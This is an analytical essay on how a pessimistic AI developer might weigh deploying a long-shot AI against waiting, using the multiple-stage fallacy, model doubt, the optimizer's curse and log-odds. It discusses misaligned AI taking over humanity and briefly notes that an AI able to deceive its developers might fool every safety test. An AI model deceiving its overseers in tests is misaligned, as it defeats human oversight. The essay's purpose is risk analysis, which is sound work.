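People often estimate the chance of an unprecedented event by dividing it into steps. A dispute over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* shows how this can go wrong. In a review of the book, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog listed five things that could prevent a catastrophe from misaligned AI. He estimated the chance that each would prevent it, assuming the earlier ones had failed.

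| What might prevent a catastrophe | Chance that it does | Chance that it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds AI that could take over | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes the AI safe | 70% | 30% |
| Researchers find better alignment methods | 70% | 30% |
| People catch dangerous AI and shut it down | 60% | 40% |
| AI is unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 80% |

Multiplying the last column gives 2.6%, the reviewer's estimate of the chance that misaligned AI kills everyone or permanently takes power from humanity. He considered even that figure appalling. He estimated the risk from deliberate misuse of AI separately, at about 8%.

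Harms replied that this was an example of what Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. People who multiply many steps tend to choose middling probabilities for each, so the product shrinks as the list grows. They may also overlook other ways of reaching the same outcome. And they often fail to adjust their later estimates for the earlier steps having happened. If ordinary training and every better method have failed, for instance, alignment has turned out to be very hard, and the later estimates should reflect that.

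The reviewer had anticipated this charge and pointed out that his estimates already assumed the earlier safeguards had failed. He added that people also make the opposite mistake of not multiplying probabilities when an argument needs many things to be true. Harms thought someone could state that assumption and still not reason with it properly. To show how easily the same method can support the opposite conclusion, he imagined someone who gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years. The chance of surviving all hundred is only about 37%, so an estimate that seems reasonable for any one year implies about a 63% chance of doom.

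Near-zero estimates of survival can arise in the same way. Suppose a pessimist thinks humanity will survive only if governments recognise the danger, agree to stop, and enforce the agreement for long enough, researchers then solve alignment, and developers use the solution. If each of these five steps has a 40% chance, the chance of survival is 1%. Raising each step to 55% raises the chance of survival to 5%. The next table shows how likely each step must be to produce the baselines in the running example and the break-even 3%.

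| Chance of survival | Each of five steps | Each of ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40% | 63% |
| 3% | 50% | 70% |
| 5% | 55% | 74% |
| 10% | 63% | 79% |

With five steps, whether the 3% long shot is worth taking depends on whether each step is slightly more or slightly less than 50% likely. With ten steps, raising the probability of each by only 11 percentage points raises the baseline from 1% to 5%.

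The size of the combined error depends on whether the individual errors are in the same direction. An estimate of 40% in place of 55% is too low by a factor of 1.375, and five such errors make the product too low by a factor of 4.9. If each estimate were equally likely to be too high or too low by that factor, and the errors were unrelated, some would cancel and the typical error in the product would be only about twofold. But a person's general outlook tends to affect every estimate. Someone who underestimates governments will probably be too pessimistic about their chances of recognising the danger, agreeing to stop and enforcing the agreement.

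Harms's other criticisms apply to the pessimist too. If governments did recognise the danger and agree to stop, they would have shown themselves more capable than the pessimist expected, so the later steps should look more likely. Keeping the first of the five chances at 40% but raising the others from 40% to 50%, 60%, 70% and 70% lifts the product from 1% to 5.9%. Humanity might also survive without a treaty. Alignment might prove easy, or an early AI might try and fail to take over, frightening everyone into stopping. If each of these has a 2% chance and they are independent, they raise an estimate of 1% to about 4.9%. Either correction makes waiting better than the long shot.

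Harms says that he, Yudkowsky and Soares are pessimistic because they have spent years looking for solutions and found none. If so, pointing out errors in a chain of multiplied steps does not undermine their pessimism. The criticism is strongest against a developer who estimates *w* through many steps and *d* by a single overall guess, because the difference in method can make waiting look worse than deploying even if both offer the same chance of survival.

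### Prognoses that hide their own errors

Doctors in intensive care also have to act on estimates of near-certain death. When they believe a patient has almost no chance of recovery, they may advise the family to withdraw life support. The patient then dies, which seems to confirm the prognosis. Medical researchers call this a self-fulfilling prophecy.

Withdrawing treatment can hide a large error in a survival estimate. Suppose 100 patients have a test result that doctors take to mean a 1% chance of survival, when the true chance with continued treatment is 10%. The doctors withdraw treatment from 90 patients, who all die, and keep treating the other ten, of whom one survives. The hospital's records show one survivor in 100, as the doctors predicted. Because the records seem to support the estimate, the next patient with the same result will get the same prognosis.

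Errors in *w* would be just as hard to detect after a long-shot deployment. If the deployment failed, nobody would be alive to check whether waiting had offered a 1% or a 10% chance of survival. If it succeeded, the survivors still wouldn't know what would have happened without it. Only waiting would test the estimate. Someone who thought 1% and 10% equally plausible, and then waited and survived, should be about 91% confident in the higher figure, because survival is ten times as likely if it is right.

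The comparison with medicine is limited in several ways. Intensive-care researchers have many patients, so they can study those whose treatment continued, or hospitals where doctors wait longer before giving up, although this evidence is imperfect because doctors tend to persist with patients who look healthier. Estimates of humanity's survival can't be checked this way, because there is only one humanity and no control group. Doctors may also withdraw treatment for reasons other than a poor chance of survival, such as the patient's wishes or the prospect of a life the patient would not have wanted.

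A developer who deploys a long-shot AI is trying to save everyone, and so is more like the surgeon in Bostrom's comparison than a doctor who withdraws treatment. Unlike the developer, though, a surgeon can learn from other patients with the same illness who refused the operation and lived.

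## If the pessimistic model is wrong, which option gains more?

A pessimist who puts baseline survival (*w*) at 1% usually bases this estimate on a model of how hard alignment is, how close rivals are and what governments will do. If the model is wrong, people who wait may have a much better chance than 1%. But deployment may also be much more likely to succeed, because some of the same factors would make both options safer. A developer who raises *w* to allow for error but leaves the deployment success chance (*d*) at 3% can reach the wrong conclusion.

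### The chance that the argument is flawed

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that when experts calculate a probability, they are really giving the probability that holds if their argument is sound. Let X be an event and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where P(X | A) means the probability of X if A is true. Their example is a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose a reader thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it is. The overall chance is then just over one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

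Their main case was the safety of particle accelerators, where the tiny number is the chance of disaster. For a pessimist about AI the tiny number is the chance of survival, but the formula works the same way, and Ord and colleagues note that doubt about an argument lowers an extremely high estimate of risk just as it raises an extremely low one. Take X to be survival by waiting. With 90% credence in a model that gives a 1% chance, and a 50% chance if the model is wrong,

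*w* = 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.9%

Of those 5.9 percentage points, 5 (85%) come from the possibility that the model is wrong. Doubling the model's own figure from 1% to 2% would raise *w* only to 6.8%, so a pessimist gains little by refining that figure.

A 10% chance of a flaw is plausible. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one paper in 1,000 and one in 100 if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and serious flaws must be more common than retractions. One of their historical examples is the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, which produced 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because the designers had left the decay of one form of lithium out of their model. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old before anyone knew that radioactivity heats it from inside, so rechecking his calculations would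 not have revealed the mistake. Nobody has built superhuman AI, so nobody can check arguments about it against a long record of similar cases.

*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* disputes that Yudkowsky, the best-known pessimist, has an exceptionally good record of thinking about AI. It argues that some of his older beliefs proved wrong and others now look overconfident.

A pessimist can reduce the doubt by finding a second argument. If two arguments each have a 10% chance of being flawed, the flaws are unrelated, and either argument alone would establish the 1% figure, there is a 1% chance that both fail, and *w* drops to about 1.5%. The 3% long shot may then once again look better than waiting. But arguments for doom often share a premise, such as the claim that a misaligned AI could defeat humanity, and if that premise is false, they all fail.

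The 50% figure is harder to defend than the 10%. Yudkowsky objects that mistakes rarely make a hard problem easier. He says that when engineers are fundamentally wrong about rocketry, the rocket usually explodes sooner than they expected. If nine out of ten ways of being wrong left survival at 1%, and only the tenth raised it to 50%, *w* would again be about 1.5%. He may be right that most surprises are unpleasant, but a 1% chance can rise much further than it can fall.

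Nobody can measure the chance of survival if the pessimist is wrong, but the developer still has to assume some figure, if only implicitly. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that people have to work with rough and disputed probabilities whenever they cannot avoid a choice and doing nothing is itself an option.

### Doubt changes both chances

The same formula applies to *d*. The table assumes a 90% credence in the pessimistic model, under which the chance of survival is 3% if the developer deploys and 1% if it waits. The rows differ in what the developer expects if the model is wrong.

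| *d* if the model is wrong | *w* if the model is wrong | Overall *d* | Overall *w* | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 8.7% | 5.9% | Deploy |
| 50% | 90% | 7.7% | 9.9% | Wait |

Suppose a developer who believes the 60% and 50% figures corrects *w* but forgets to correct *d*. It will compare a 3% chance of survival from deploying with 5.9% from waiting, and so it will wait, which lowers humanity's chance of survival by 2.8 points. With the 50% and 90% figures, a developer making the same mistake would still be right to wait, but would think waiting was better by 6.9 points instead of 2.2.

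Deploying gains two points over waiting if the pessimistic model is right, which has a 90% chance, so this case adds 1.8 points to its expected advantage. For waiting to be the better option overall, it has to lead by more than 18 points in the remaining 10% of cases. The lead it needs grows with the developer's confidence in the model.

| Credence in the pessimistic model | Lead that waiting needs if the model is wrong |
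|---|---|
| 50% | 2 points |
| 80% | 8 points |
| 90% | 18 points |
| 95% | 38 points |
| 98% | 98 points |
| 99% | No lead is enough |

If deploying is better when the pessimistic model is wrong too, as it is with 60% and 50%, then it remains the better option however much the developer doubts the model, and arguing that pessimists are overconfident doesn't change the decision.

Which option gains more depends on which of the pessimist's assumptions is wrong. If governments can sustain a halt, waiting becomes much safer and the risk of deploying hardly changes. If only careful developers can align a powerful AI, and this developer is careful, deploying gains more, because careless rivals are still dangerous. If alignment is easy for everyone, both options become fairly safe and there is little need for a pivotal act. A developer could assign a separate probability to each possibility.

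| What is true | Credence | *d* | *w* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pessimistic model | 90% | 3% | 1% |
| Alignment is easy for everyone | 4% | 80% | 85% |
| Only careful developers can align AI | 2% | 60% | 20% |
| Governments can sustain a halt | 4% | 5% | 60% |
| Overall | | 7.3% | 7.1% |

With these made-up numbers, the options are almost equal. Moving one percentage point of credence from careful developers to governments makes *d* about 6.8% and *w* 7.5%, so waiting becomes better. Two developers who are equally pessimistic overall can therefore disagree about whether to wait because they have different ideas about how they might be wrong.

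There is a general reason to expect waiting to do well when the pessimist is wrong, which is that the developer can still deploy later. A developer whose system would work loses that chance by waiting only if it never discovers that the system is safe, or if a rival's AI kills everyone first. But if a developer deploys and the system fails, everyone dies, even if governments would have agreed to a halt the following year. This reason for waiting is weaker the closer rivals are to launching, and a developer who is sure that one of them will launch within weeks can still reasonably expect deployment to be better even if the pessimist is wrong.

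### Acting as if the scheme will work

Some people who expect doom think they should act as if their own scheme will succeed, because if it can't, everyone is dead anyway. Yudkowsky argued against this in "Death With Dignity", his 2022 essay on how to keep working when survival looks hopeless.

The reasoning he attacks has a sound core. If everyone will die whichever option the developer chooses, the choice makes no difference, and the same is true if everyone will survive either way. It follows that

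*d* − *w* = P(only deploying saves humanity) − P(only waiting saves humanity)

The developer can therefore ignore the hopeless worlds, however probable they are, and plan for the few in which its choice matters. A doctor choosing between two drugs likewise ignores the patients whom neither drug could save. On this view, which agrees with the simple rule, someone who believes *d* is 3% and *w* is 1% but refuses to deploy because the system will almost certainly fail is giving weight to worlds that should have none.

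A developer who says "we're dead anyway unless this works" is mistakenly counting only the worlds in which the scheme works, which amounts to setting *w* at zero. Suppose instead that *d* is 3%, *w* is 5%, and there is no world in which both options save humanity. Out of 100 equally likely worlds, the choice matters in eight, and waiting is the right option in five of those.

Yudkowsky's objections are largely about what happens to people who start reasoning this way. He thinks that if humanity survives, it will probably be because people kept facing the facts and doing useful work, and so had the resources and judgement to take advantage of some unforeseen piece of luck. Luck of some kind is much more likely than the specific piece of luck a particular scheme needs.

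He also warns that people seldom stop at one convenient assumption. Each time they meet an unpleasant fact, they assume it away, reasoning that they would be doomed if it were true. If each assumption independently has a 20% chance of being correct, two are both correct 4% of the time, and three are all correct only 0.8% of the time. A plan that beats a 1% baseline with two such assumptions therefore falls below it with a third.

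He thinks desperate schemes usually do harm. Their inventors dismiss objections by saying everyone is doomed otherwise, and the schemes divert effort from work that would be useful if an unexpected opportunity came up.

He supports none of this with past cases, and a supporter of a particular long shot could dispute his forecast of how humanity might survive. His strongest argument against long shots concerns the 3% estimate itself. He thinks that a scheme for aligning AI that at first seems to have a 40% chance of working has practically no chance, and that even one that seemed to him certain to work would have perhaps a 50% chance. Those figures are his impressions, but a first estimate as low as 3% leaves a developer very little room for such a correction.

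### "Play to your outs"

In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish adopted Yudkowsky's aim of raising the log-odds of survival but found his slogan depressing. He proposed "play to your outs" instead, a phrase from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. Outs are the cards that could still win the game for a player who is far behind. That player does better to work out what they are and play as if one will turn up, even if that is unlikely, because trying to limit the damage usually leads to a loss.

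Ladish expects people to spend much of their time looking for outs, such as alignment methods, talented researchers, or policies that would give everyone more time. He says he is not advising them to bet on one clever scheme. He distinguishes "comfortable improbabilities" from things that must work for humanity to survive. Any successful plan will probably need several things to go right, so he thinks it is legitimate to work on one of them even if the others look unlikely.

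By that standard, alignment research is a good bet, since many routes to survival need it and a failed research project usually leaves the other routes open. A failed deployment of an unverified AI closes them. Betting on deployment loses nothing if it is the only route that can work, but is foolish if others could work too.

Readers pressed this point in an online discussion, *Okay, but isn’t “playing to your outs” encouraging people to do crazy or violent things?* They said *Magic* players can often work out what their outs are, whereas people facing advanced AI cannot, and may ruin a chance they never noticed. One reader added that if one of your outs is that the next few turns will be less devastating than you think, almost any desperate play is worse than ordinary good play. A developer with a *w* of 5.9% is in nearly this position, because 85% of its hope in waiting comes from the possibility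 that things are less bad than its model implies. But the reader's conclusion does not always apply to the developer, because deploying might also go better if things are less bad.

Another reader thought that plans based on a special assumption would damage humanity's chances wherever the assumption was false, especially if different groups committed to different plans. The arithmetic supports the worry. Suppose two developers launch at the same time, each system has an independent 3% chance of success, and either failure is fatal. Humanity's chance of survival is then 0.09%.

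Another objection was that plans that do enormous damage are much easier to find than plans that solve the problem, so a slogan that inspires many good plans and a few dangerous ones could still do harm overall. Ladish granted the concern but replied that people drawn to rash, destructive plans tend to carry them out badly, citing Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. This reply is less reassuring when the people run a competent AI company that already has the system. Ladish was more worried that pessimism would stop people from looking for good plans, and said a leading alignment researcher had told him that Yudkowsky's constant criticism had hurt their motivation.

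### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

Even a developer free of wishful thinking should expect its chosen plan to be worse than it looks. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who pick the option with the highest estimated value will be disappointed on average, even when the estimates are unbiased. The option with the highest estimate is probably good, overestimated, or both.

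Suppose a developer considers ten plans for using its AI, each with a true 1% chance of saving humanity. Its estimates are equally likely to be too high or too low, and are typically wrong by a factor of three. The best-looking plan will then seem to have about a 5% chance. With three plans, the best would seem to have about 2.5%, and with thirty, about 9%. Considering more plans raises the highest estimate even if every plan is equally poor. If *w* is 3%, the developer with ten plans will deploy because deployment seems to offer 5%, and will cut humanity's chance from 3% to 1%.

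The effect weakens when some options really are better than others, because the best option is then more likely to have the highest estimate. It weakens more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported, because their original simulation contained an error, which they corrected in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007). For three options whose true values are one standard deviation of the estimating error apart, the average disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations, not 0.22 as first reported. This is the kind of calculation error that worries Ord and colleagues.

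The optimiser's curse favours highly uncertain options most. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated a choice among 30 charity programmes that were equally good on average. Half were well studied, and the other half were speculative, with errors four times as large. The programme with the highest estimate was speculative 93% of the time, and choosing it was usually a mistake. Ignoring all the speculative programmes saved nearly twice as many lives.

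Waiting is not well studied, and a developer may be just as wrong about *w* as about *d*. But the developer may well be considering this deployment because it looked best out of ten schemes, whereas it did not select waiting that way.

The curse is weaker when the plans share some of their errors. If the developer is too optimistic about alignment in general, it will overrate all ten plans, but this will not push one ahead of the others. If half the variance of the errors (the square of their spread) were shared, the best-looking of the ten plans would typically seem to have about a 3% chance instead of 5%. The shared optimism would still affect the comparison with waiting if it raised *d* more than *w*.

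### How far to discount the long shot

Smith and Winkler recommend mixing each estimate with what one would have expected before doing the analysis. In the simple version that titotal explains,

discounted estimate = *α* × estimate + (1 − *α*) × prior expectation

The weight *α* is 1/(1 + *r*²), where *r* is the spread of the errors divided by the spread of the true values. It is close to 1 when analysts make small errors about plans that differ greatly, so their estimates need little correction, and close to 0 when they make large errors about similar plans. In the example of ten identical plans, *α* is exactly 0, so the 5% estimate should be discounted to 1%.

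The next table applies this to a developer who thinks that a typical desperate plan has a 0.1% chance of success.

| Spread of errors compared with true differences | Weight *α* | A plan that looks like 3% | A plan that looks like 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as large | 0.8 | 2.4% | 4.0% |
| Equal | 0.5 | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| Twice as large | 0.2 | 0.7% | 1.1% |

Against a baseline of 1%, the plan estimated at 3% is still worth choosing in the top two rows but not in the bottom one. The break-even weight is about 0.31, which corresponds to errors about one and a half times as spread out as the true differences between plans.

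Nobody knows how much weight to give a long shot. Finding out would take a record of what happened after many similar deployments, and if the pessimist is right, the first failure would leave no chance to try again. titotal lists further difficulties, including the chance that very large errors are more common than a bell curve implies, which would require a bigger discount. Discounts can be large when evidence is thin. The charity evaluator GiveWell multiplies its estimate for deworming programmes by 0.13, because the evidence that they raise incomes comes almost entirely from follow-ups to one experiment. The same factor would reduce a long shot's chance of success from 3% to about 0.4%, though evidence on deworming doesn't bear directly on AI.

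If critics have already tried hard to find faults in the plan and lowered the estimate accordingly, a developer should discount it less, to avoid correcting for the same errors twice. Ord and colleagues suggest that one team assess a risk objectively and another try to show that the danger is real, with repeated rounds of mutual criticism. For a long shot, the critics should not work for whoever most wants to launch, and they would look for reasons why the system would fail and for ways of surviving without it.

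The developer also has to discount its estimate of *d* for the hopeful worlds. If it allows a 10% chance that the pessimistic model is wrong, with *d* at 60% and *w* at 50% in that case, its overall estimates are 8.7% for deploying and 5.9% for waiting. Overestimating *d* by a factor of 1.5, instead of three, is now enough to make waiting the better option. A developer that cuts both of its figures for *d* by more than about a third, and leaves *w* unchanged, should therefore wait.

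## Do log-odds of survival clarify the choice or distort it?

A pessimist who doubles a one-in-a-thousand chance of survival will still describe it as practically zero. Yudkowsky proposed measuring gains in survival odds on a log-odds scale, where doubling a tiny chance counts as a full step. The scale is good for weighing evidence and comparing research projects. But a developer who averages log-odds when deciding whether to take a long shot can choose the option with the lower chance of survival.

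In base 2, the log-odds of a probability *p* are

log₂[*p* / (1 − *p*)]

and one unit, or bit, is a doubling of the odds. Even odds score zero, and anything less likely than that has a negative score. The last column of the table shows what deploying the 3% long shot would do to each baseline.

| Chance of survival | Odds | Log-odds in bits | Effect of deploying at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −6.6 | +1.6 bits |
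| 3% | 3 to 97 | −5.0 | None |
| 5% | 1 to 19 | −4.2 | −0.8 bits |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −3.2 | −1.8 bits |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 | −5.0 bits |

If the developer knows both *d* and *w*, log-odds lead to the same choice as probabilities, and only the sizes of the gaps change. *Defence from extinction and log-odds* (Howes, 2020) describes the scale as stretching out probabilities near 0 and 1.

### From the logistic success curve to "dignity"

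*Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, published by MIRI in 2017, is an imaginary conversation by Yudkowsky about a company whose head sees no need to think about security yet. Amber, an investor, hopes that good advice could raise the chance of a secure system from 0% to 10%. Coral, a security expert, replies that distances on the "logistic success curve" are in "multiplicative odds, not additive percentage points". If the odds against success are 1,000,000 to 1, tactful advice might improve them to 200,000 to 1. This fivefold improvement is worth 2.3 bits, but it raises the chance of success only from 0.0001% to 0.0005%. Reaching 10% from the original odds would take more than seven such improvements.

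The curve of success probability against log-odds is almost flat at the bottom, steepest at 50%, and almost flat again at the top. Coral thinks a project with a 15% chance is on a much better part of the curve, where people can sensibly look for ways to reach 30% or 80%. Going from 15% to 30% takes only 1.3 bits of log-odds and adds 15 percentage points.

Coral used the curve to explain why people should give up on hopeless projects. Five years later, in "Death With Dignity", Yudkowsky used it to encourage people to keep working on one he thought was nearly hopeless. He defined "dignity" as humanity's log-odds of survival, so a project that doubles the chance "from 0% to 0%" earns one bit of dignity. The essay appeared on 1 April, but a colleague explained, with Yudkowsky's approval, that the only jokes were its title and an answer about the date.

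One admirer of the essay thought its purpose was psychological. People who care only about whether humanity survives may give up if they expect it not to. They could cheer themselves up by believing in some unlikely plan, but that false belief would spoil their other judgements. If they aim to raise the log-odds instead, they can make progress without deceiving themselves. The admirer acknowledged the risk that the best action for the new goal may not be the best one for survival.

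### What log-odds make easier to see

Near zero, a gain in log-odds, measured in bits, depends almost entirely on the ratio of the new chance to the old one. Unlike that ratio, the change in log-odds has the same size whether one measures survival or doom. Raising the chance of survival from 1% to 3% is a change of 1.6 bits either way.

Log-odds are also the natural scale for evidence, because independent pieces of evidence add up on it:

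new log-odds = old log-odds + log₂(likelihood ratio)

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose a system that would save humanity has an 80% chance of passing some safety test, and a system that would not has a 20% chance. The likelihood ratio is 4, so passing adds 2 bits to the log-odds and raises a 3% chance of success to 11%. Passing a second test of the same kind raises it to 33%, and a third raises it to 66%. The three results are equally strong evidence, though they add 8, 22 and 33 percentage points. This calculation assumes the tests are independent, but an AI that can deceive its developers in one test might well do so in all three.

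Log-odds also simplify chains of steps. Howes shows that when several factors multiply to give a small probability, its log-odds are roughly the sum of the logarithms of the factors. A pessimist who thinks survival requires five steps, each with a 40% chance, has a *w* of 1%. Raising any one step to 80% doubles *w* to 2%, which adds about one bit. A treaty campaigner and an alignment researcher could therefore compare their work in the same unit, even though neither makes survival likely.

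The alignment researcher Paul Christiano disagreed with most of the essay's factual claims but liked the unit. He thought it would help people with very different views of the danger talk to each other. Suppose he puts the chance of doom at 20% and Yudkowsky puts it at 99%, and then there is a spectacular breakthrough in alignment. Christiano might lower his estimate to 10%, and Yudkowsky might lower his to 98%. That halves Christiano's estimate but reduces Yudkowsky's by only about a hundredth. In log-odds of survival, the changes are 1.2 and 1.0 bits, so they nearly agree about how much the breakthrough helped, even though they disagree about how much help humanity needs.

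Another reader compared this to opening a combination lock in the dark. Learning one digit provides 3.3 bits of information, because it rules out nine tenths of the combinations. Two people can agree on that even if one thinks the lock has three dials, leaving 6.6 bits to find, and the other thinks it has ten, leaving about 30.

A third reader gave conditions under which the agreement would be exact. Suppose alignment succeeds if research quality passes some threshold, and uncertainty about quality follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal one. Each unit of improvement in average quality then adds the same number of bits wherever the threshold is. But the result depends on the shape of the curve. With a normal distribution, an improvement of a tenth of a standard deviation adds 0.38 bits to a 1% chance and only 0.23 bits to a 50% chance,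 so a pessimist and an optimist would score the same research differently. Howes found that statisticians use log-odds mainly for mathematical convenience, and quoted a warning that this does not make them a more realistic model of the world.

A long shot, however, replaces humanity's existing chance instead of adding to it. It sets the log-odds to −5.0 bits whatever they were before. Someone with a 1% baseline thinks deploying gains 1.6 bits, while someone with a 50% baseline thinks it loses 5.0. They can't agree on how much the deployment helps without first agreeing on the baseline, whereas Christiano and Yudkowsky could agree on how much the breakthrough helps while still disagreeing about the baseline.

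### Why some bits are worth more than others

One more bit of log-odds raises the chance of survival by very different amounts depending on the starting chance. If the starting chance is *p*, the increase is *p*(1 − *p*)/(1 + *p*).

| Starting chance | Chance after gaining one bit | Percentage points added | Lives saved in expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 | 8 million |
| 1% | 2.0% | 1.0 | 78 million |
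| 10% | 18.2% | 8.2 | 655 million |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 | 1.3 billion |
| 90% | 94.7% | 4.7 | 379 million |
| 99% | 99.5% | 0.5 | 40 million |

Going from 1% to 5% and going from 50% to 84% both raise the log-odds of survival by 2.4 bits, but the second adds almost 34 percentage points to the chance of survival instead of 4. Anyone who can fund only one of these improvements should choose the second.

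Yudkowsky seems to agree. He wrote in the essay that he worked hardest, to the point of burning out, when he thought survival was about 50% likely. He explained that the more important times are when the curve is steeper. Someone who valued every bit of log-odds equally would have had no reason to work harder then.

Howes asks whether any scale could make each step of risk reduction worth the same effort. He compares halving an extinction risk of 50% with halving one of 1%. If the risk comes only once and survival has a fixed value, the first improvement is worth 50 times as much as the second, because it adds 25 percentage points instead of half a point. If the figures are instead yearly rates and the improvement is permanent, the second is worth 50 times as much as the first. Humanity can expect to last 1/*p* years at a yearly rate of *p*, so halving the rate adds another 1/*p* years, which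 is 2 years at a rate of 50% and 100 years at a rate of 1%.

In bits, the improvements are worth 1.6 and 1.0, and both figures are wrong. Howes wonders whether to keep probabilities separate from the value of outcomes, which is a good idea for a long shot. The developer can use bits to work out *d* and *w*, but should convert back to probabilities before asking how much is at stake.

### How averaging log-odds reverses the verdict

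Suppose a developer thinks *w*, the probability that humanity survives if the developer waits, is equally likely to be 0.1% or 9.9%. For a single choice, only the mean matters. It is 5%, so waiting is better than the 3% long shot. In 1,000 such situations, on average, waiting would save humanity 50 times and deploying 30 times.

A developer who thinks in log-odds might average those instead. The two values of *w* are −10.0 and −3.2 bits, which average to −6.6, a probability of about 1%. The long shot then looks three times as good as waiting, so the developer deploys, and humanity's chance of survival falls from 5% to 3%.

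This happens because log-odds are concave below 50%, so a fall in probability loses more bits than an equal rise gains. Falling from 5% to 0.1% loses 5.7 bits, while rising by the same 4.9 percentage points, to 9.9%, gains only 1.1. The lower probability therefore has more effect on the average. Above 50% the curve is convex and the error reverses. If someone's chance of survival is equally likely to be 90.1% or 99.9%, their overall chance is 95%, but averaging the log-odds gives about 99%. Going by that average, they would turn down a known 97% chance of survival to keep a 95% one.

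The size of the error from averaging log-odds depends on differences between tiny probabilities that nobody can tell apart. If the lower value of *w* is one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the mean only falls from 5% to 4.95%, but the figure from averaging log-odds drops from 1% to 0.03%. If the lower value is exactly zero, its log-odds are minus infinity, and so is the average, however little credence the developer gives it. A developer who averaged log-odds, and was 99% sure that *w* was 10% and 1% sure that it was zero, would therefore prefer any long shot with a nonzero chance of working.

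Even with ordinary values, averaging log-odds makes it far too easy to justify deployment. The next table shows how confident a developer must be that baseline survival is 1% before the 3% long shot looks better than waiting.

| Possible baselines | Confidence needed, averaging probabilities | Confidence needed, averaging log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or 5% | 50% | 32% |
| 1% or 10% | 78% | 53% |

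A developer who is 60% confident in 1%, and gives the rest to 10%, should wait, but would deploy on the basis of log-odds.

Averaging log-odds does the most harm to people whose hope of survival rests on their pessimistic model being wrong. For example, a developer might have 90% credence in a model that puts the chance of survival at 3% if they deploy (*d*) and 1% if they wait (*w*). If the model is wrong, *d* is 50% and *w* is 90%. Averaging the probabilities gives a 7.7% chance of survival from deploying and 9.9% from waiting. Averaging the log-odds instead gives 4.2% and 2.0%, so deploying looks more than twice as good. Most of the case for waiting came from the small chance that the model is wrong, and averaging log-odds gives that chance very little weight.

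The same thing can happen when choosing between research projects. At a baseline of 1%, a project that is certain to add half a bit raises survival by about 0.4 percentage points. One with a 10% chance of adding four bits, and otherwise nothing, raises it by 1.3 points on average. The first project has the higher expected gain in bits, 0.5 against 0.4, but the second saves about three times as many lives in expectation. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay argued that pessimists who care about probability have a reason to favour work that would help if their model is wrong and humanity is really near the middle of the curve, where its chances are easier to raise. Pessimists who care about log-odds don't have this reason, because a bit counts the same everywhere on the curve.

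### Whether anyone should maximise expected log-odds

Ladish took the essay to mean that people should maximise the log-odds of humanity's survival. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, objected in the comments that this goal is incoherent because it violates the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, a few conditions for consistent preferences among gambles. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone who satisfies these conditions acts as if maximising the expected value of some measure of how good each outcome is. When the only outcomes are survival and extinction, that means choosing whichever option makes survival more likely.

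Taylor's example compares a flat 0.5% chance of human survival with a lottery that is equally likely to leave humanity with a 0.1% or a 1% chance. The lottery is better because it gives a 0.55% chance overall. But someone who resolves the lottery first and then averages the log-odds of the two results scores it at −8.3 bits, below −7.6 for the flat 0.5%. The preferred option therefore depends on the order in which the uncertainty is resolved, although that order has no effect on whether anyone survives.

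People with preferences like this can lose money for nothing. *On expected utility, part 2* describes someone who will pay a dollar to swap one ticket for another before a coin flip. If the coin lands heads, they will pay another dollar to swap back, leaving them two dollars poorer with the ticket they started with. A trader could do something similar with Taylor's lottery. The trader could first describe the lottery as a single 0.55% chance and charge a fee to swap the flat 0.5% chance for it, then describe it as a coin flip followed by a draw and charge again to reverse the swap.

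She also pointed out that people maximising expected log-odds might avoid learning about their chances. Suppose *w* is 1%, and a developer's system is equally likely to have a 0.1% or a 5.9% chance of success, so that *d* is 3%. A free test would reveal which. Without the test, the developer deploys and humanity has a 3% chance of survival. With it, the developer deploys only if the system's chance is 5.9%, and humanity's average chance is (5.9% + 1%)/2, or 3.45%. The test saves 36 million lives in expectation. But it lowers the expected log-odds from −5.0 bits to −5.3, so a developer maximising expected log-odds would refuse it.

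Taylor's conclusion that more variance lowers expected log-odds is right for survival chances below 50%, which are the ones a pessimist has to deal with. This is because the logarithm is concave, not convex as she wrote. Above 50%, log-odds are convex, so someone maximising them would overvalue information.

It is also unclear, as Taylor noted, which kinds of uncertainty to average over. A 5% chance of survival is also a 5% chance of certain survival and a 95% chance of certain extinction. Certain survival has log-odds of plus infinity and certain extinction has log-odds of minus infinity, so averaging over the final outcomes gives no answer. The problem disappears if one works out the overall probability first and converts it to log-odds only at the end. Taylor accepted that this would be consistent, because it is the same as maximising the chance of success.

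Another commenter defended the essay in a similar way, by comparing bits to dollars. People measure their wealth in dollars without thinking every dollar is equally valuable, and they could likewise measure progress in bits without trying to maximise the expected number of bits.

### The comparison with a gambler's bankroll

Yudkowsky replied to Taylor that pursuing log-odds makes sense in the short term for the same reason that sensible gamblers bet only part of their bankroll. His example was a bet with a 51% chance of doubling one's money and a 49% chance of losing all of it. The bet gains 2% on average, but nobody who expects to keep betting should take it. A gambler who stakes everything on ten such bets in a row has about a 0.1% chance of ending with any money.

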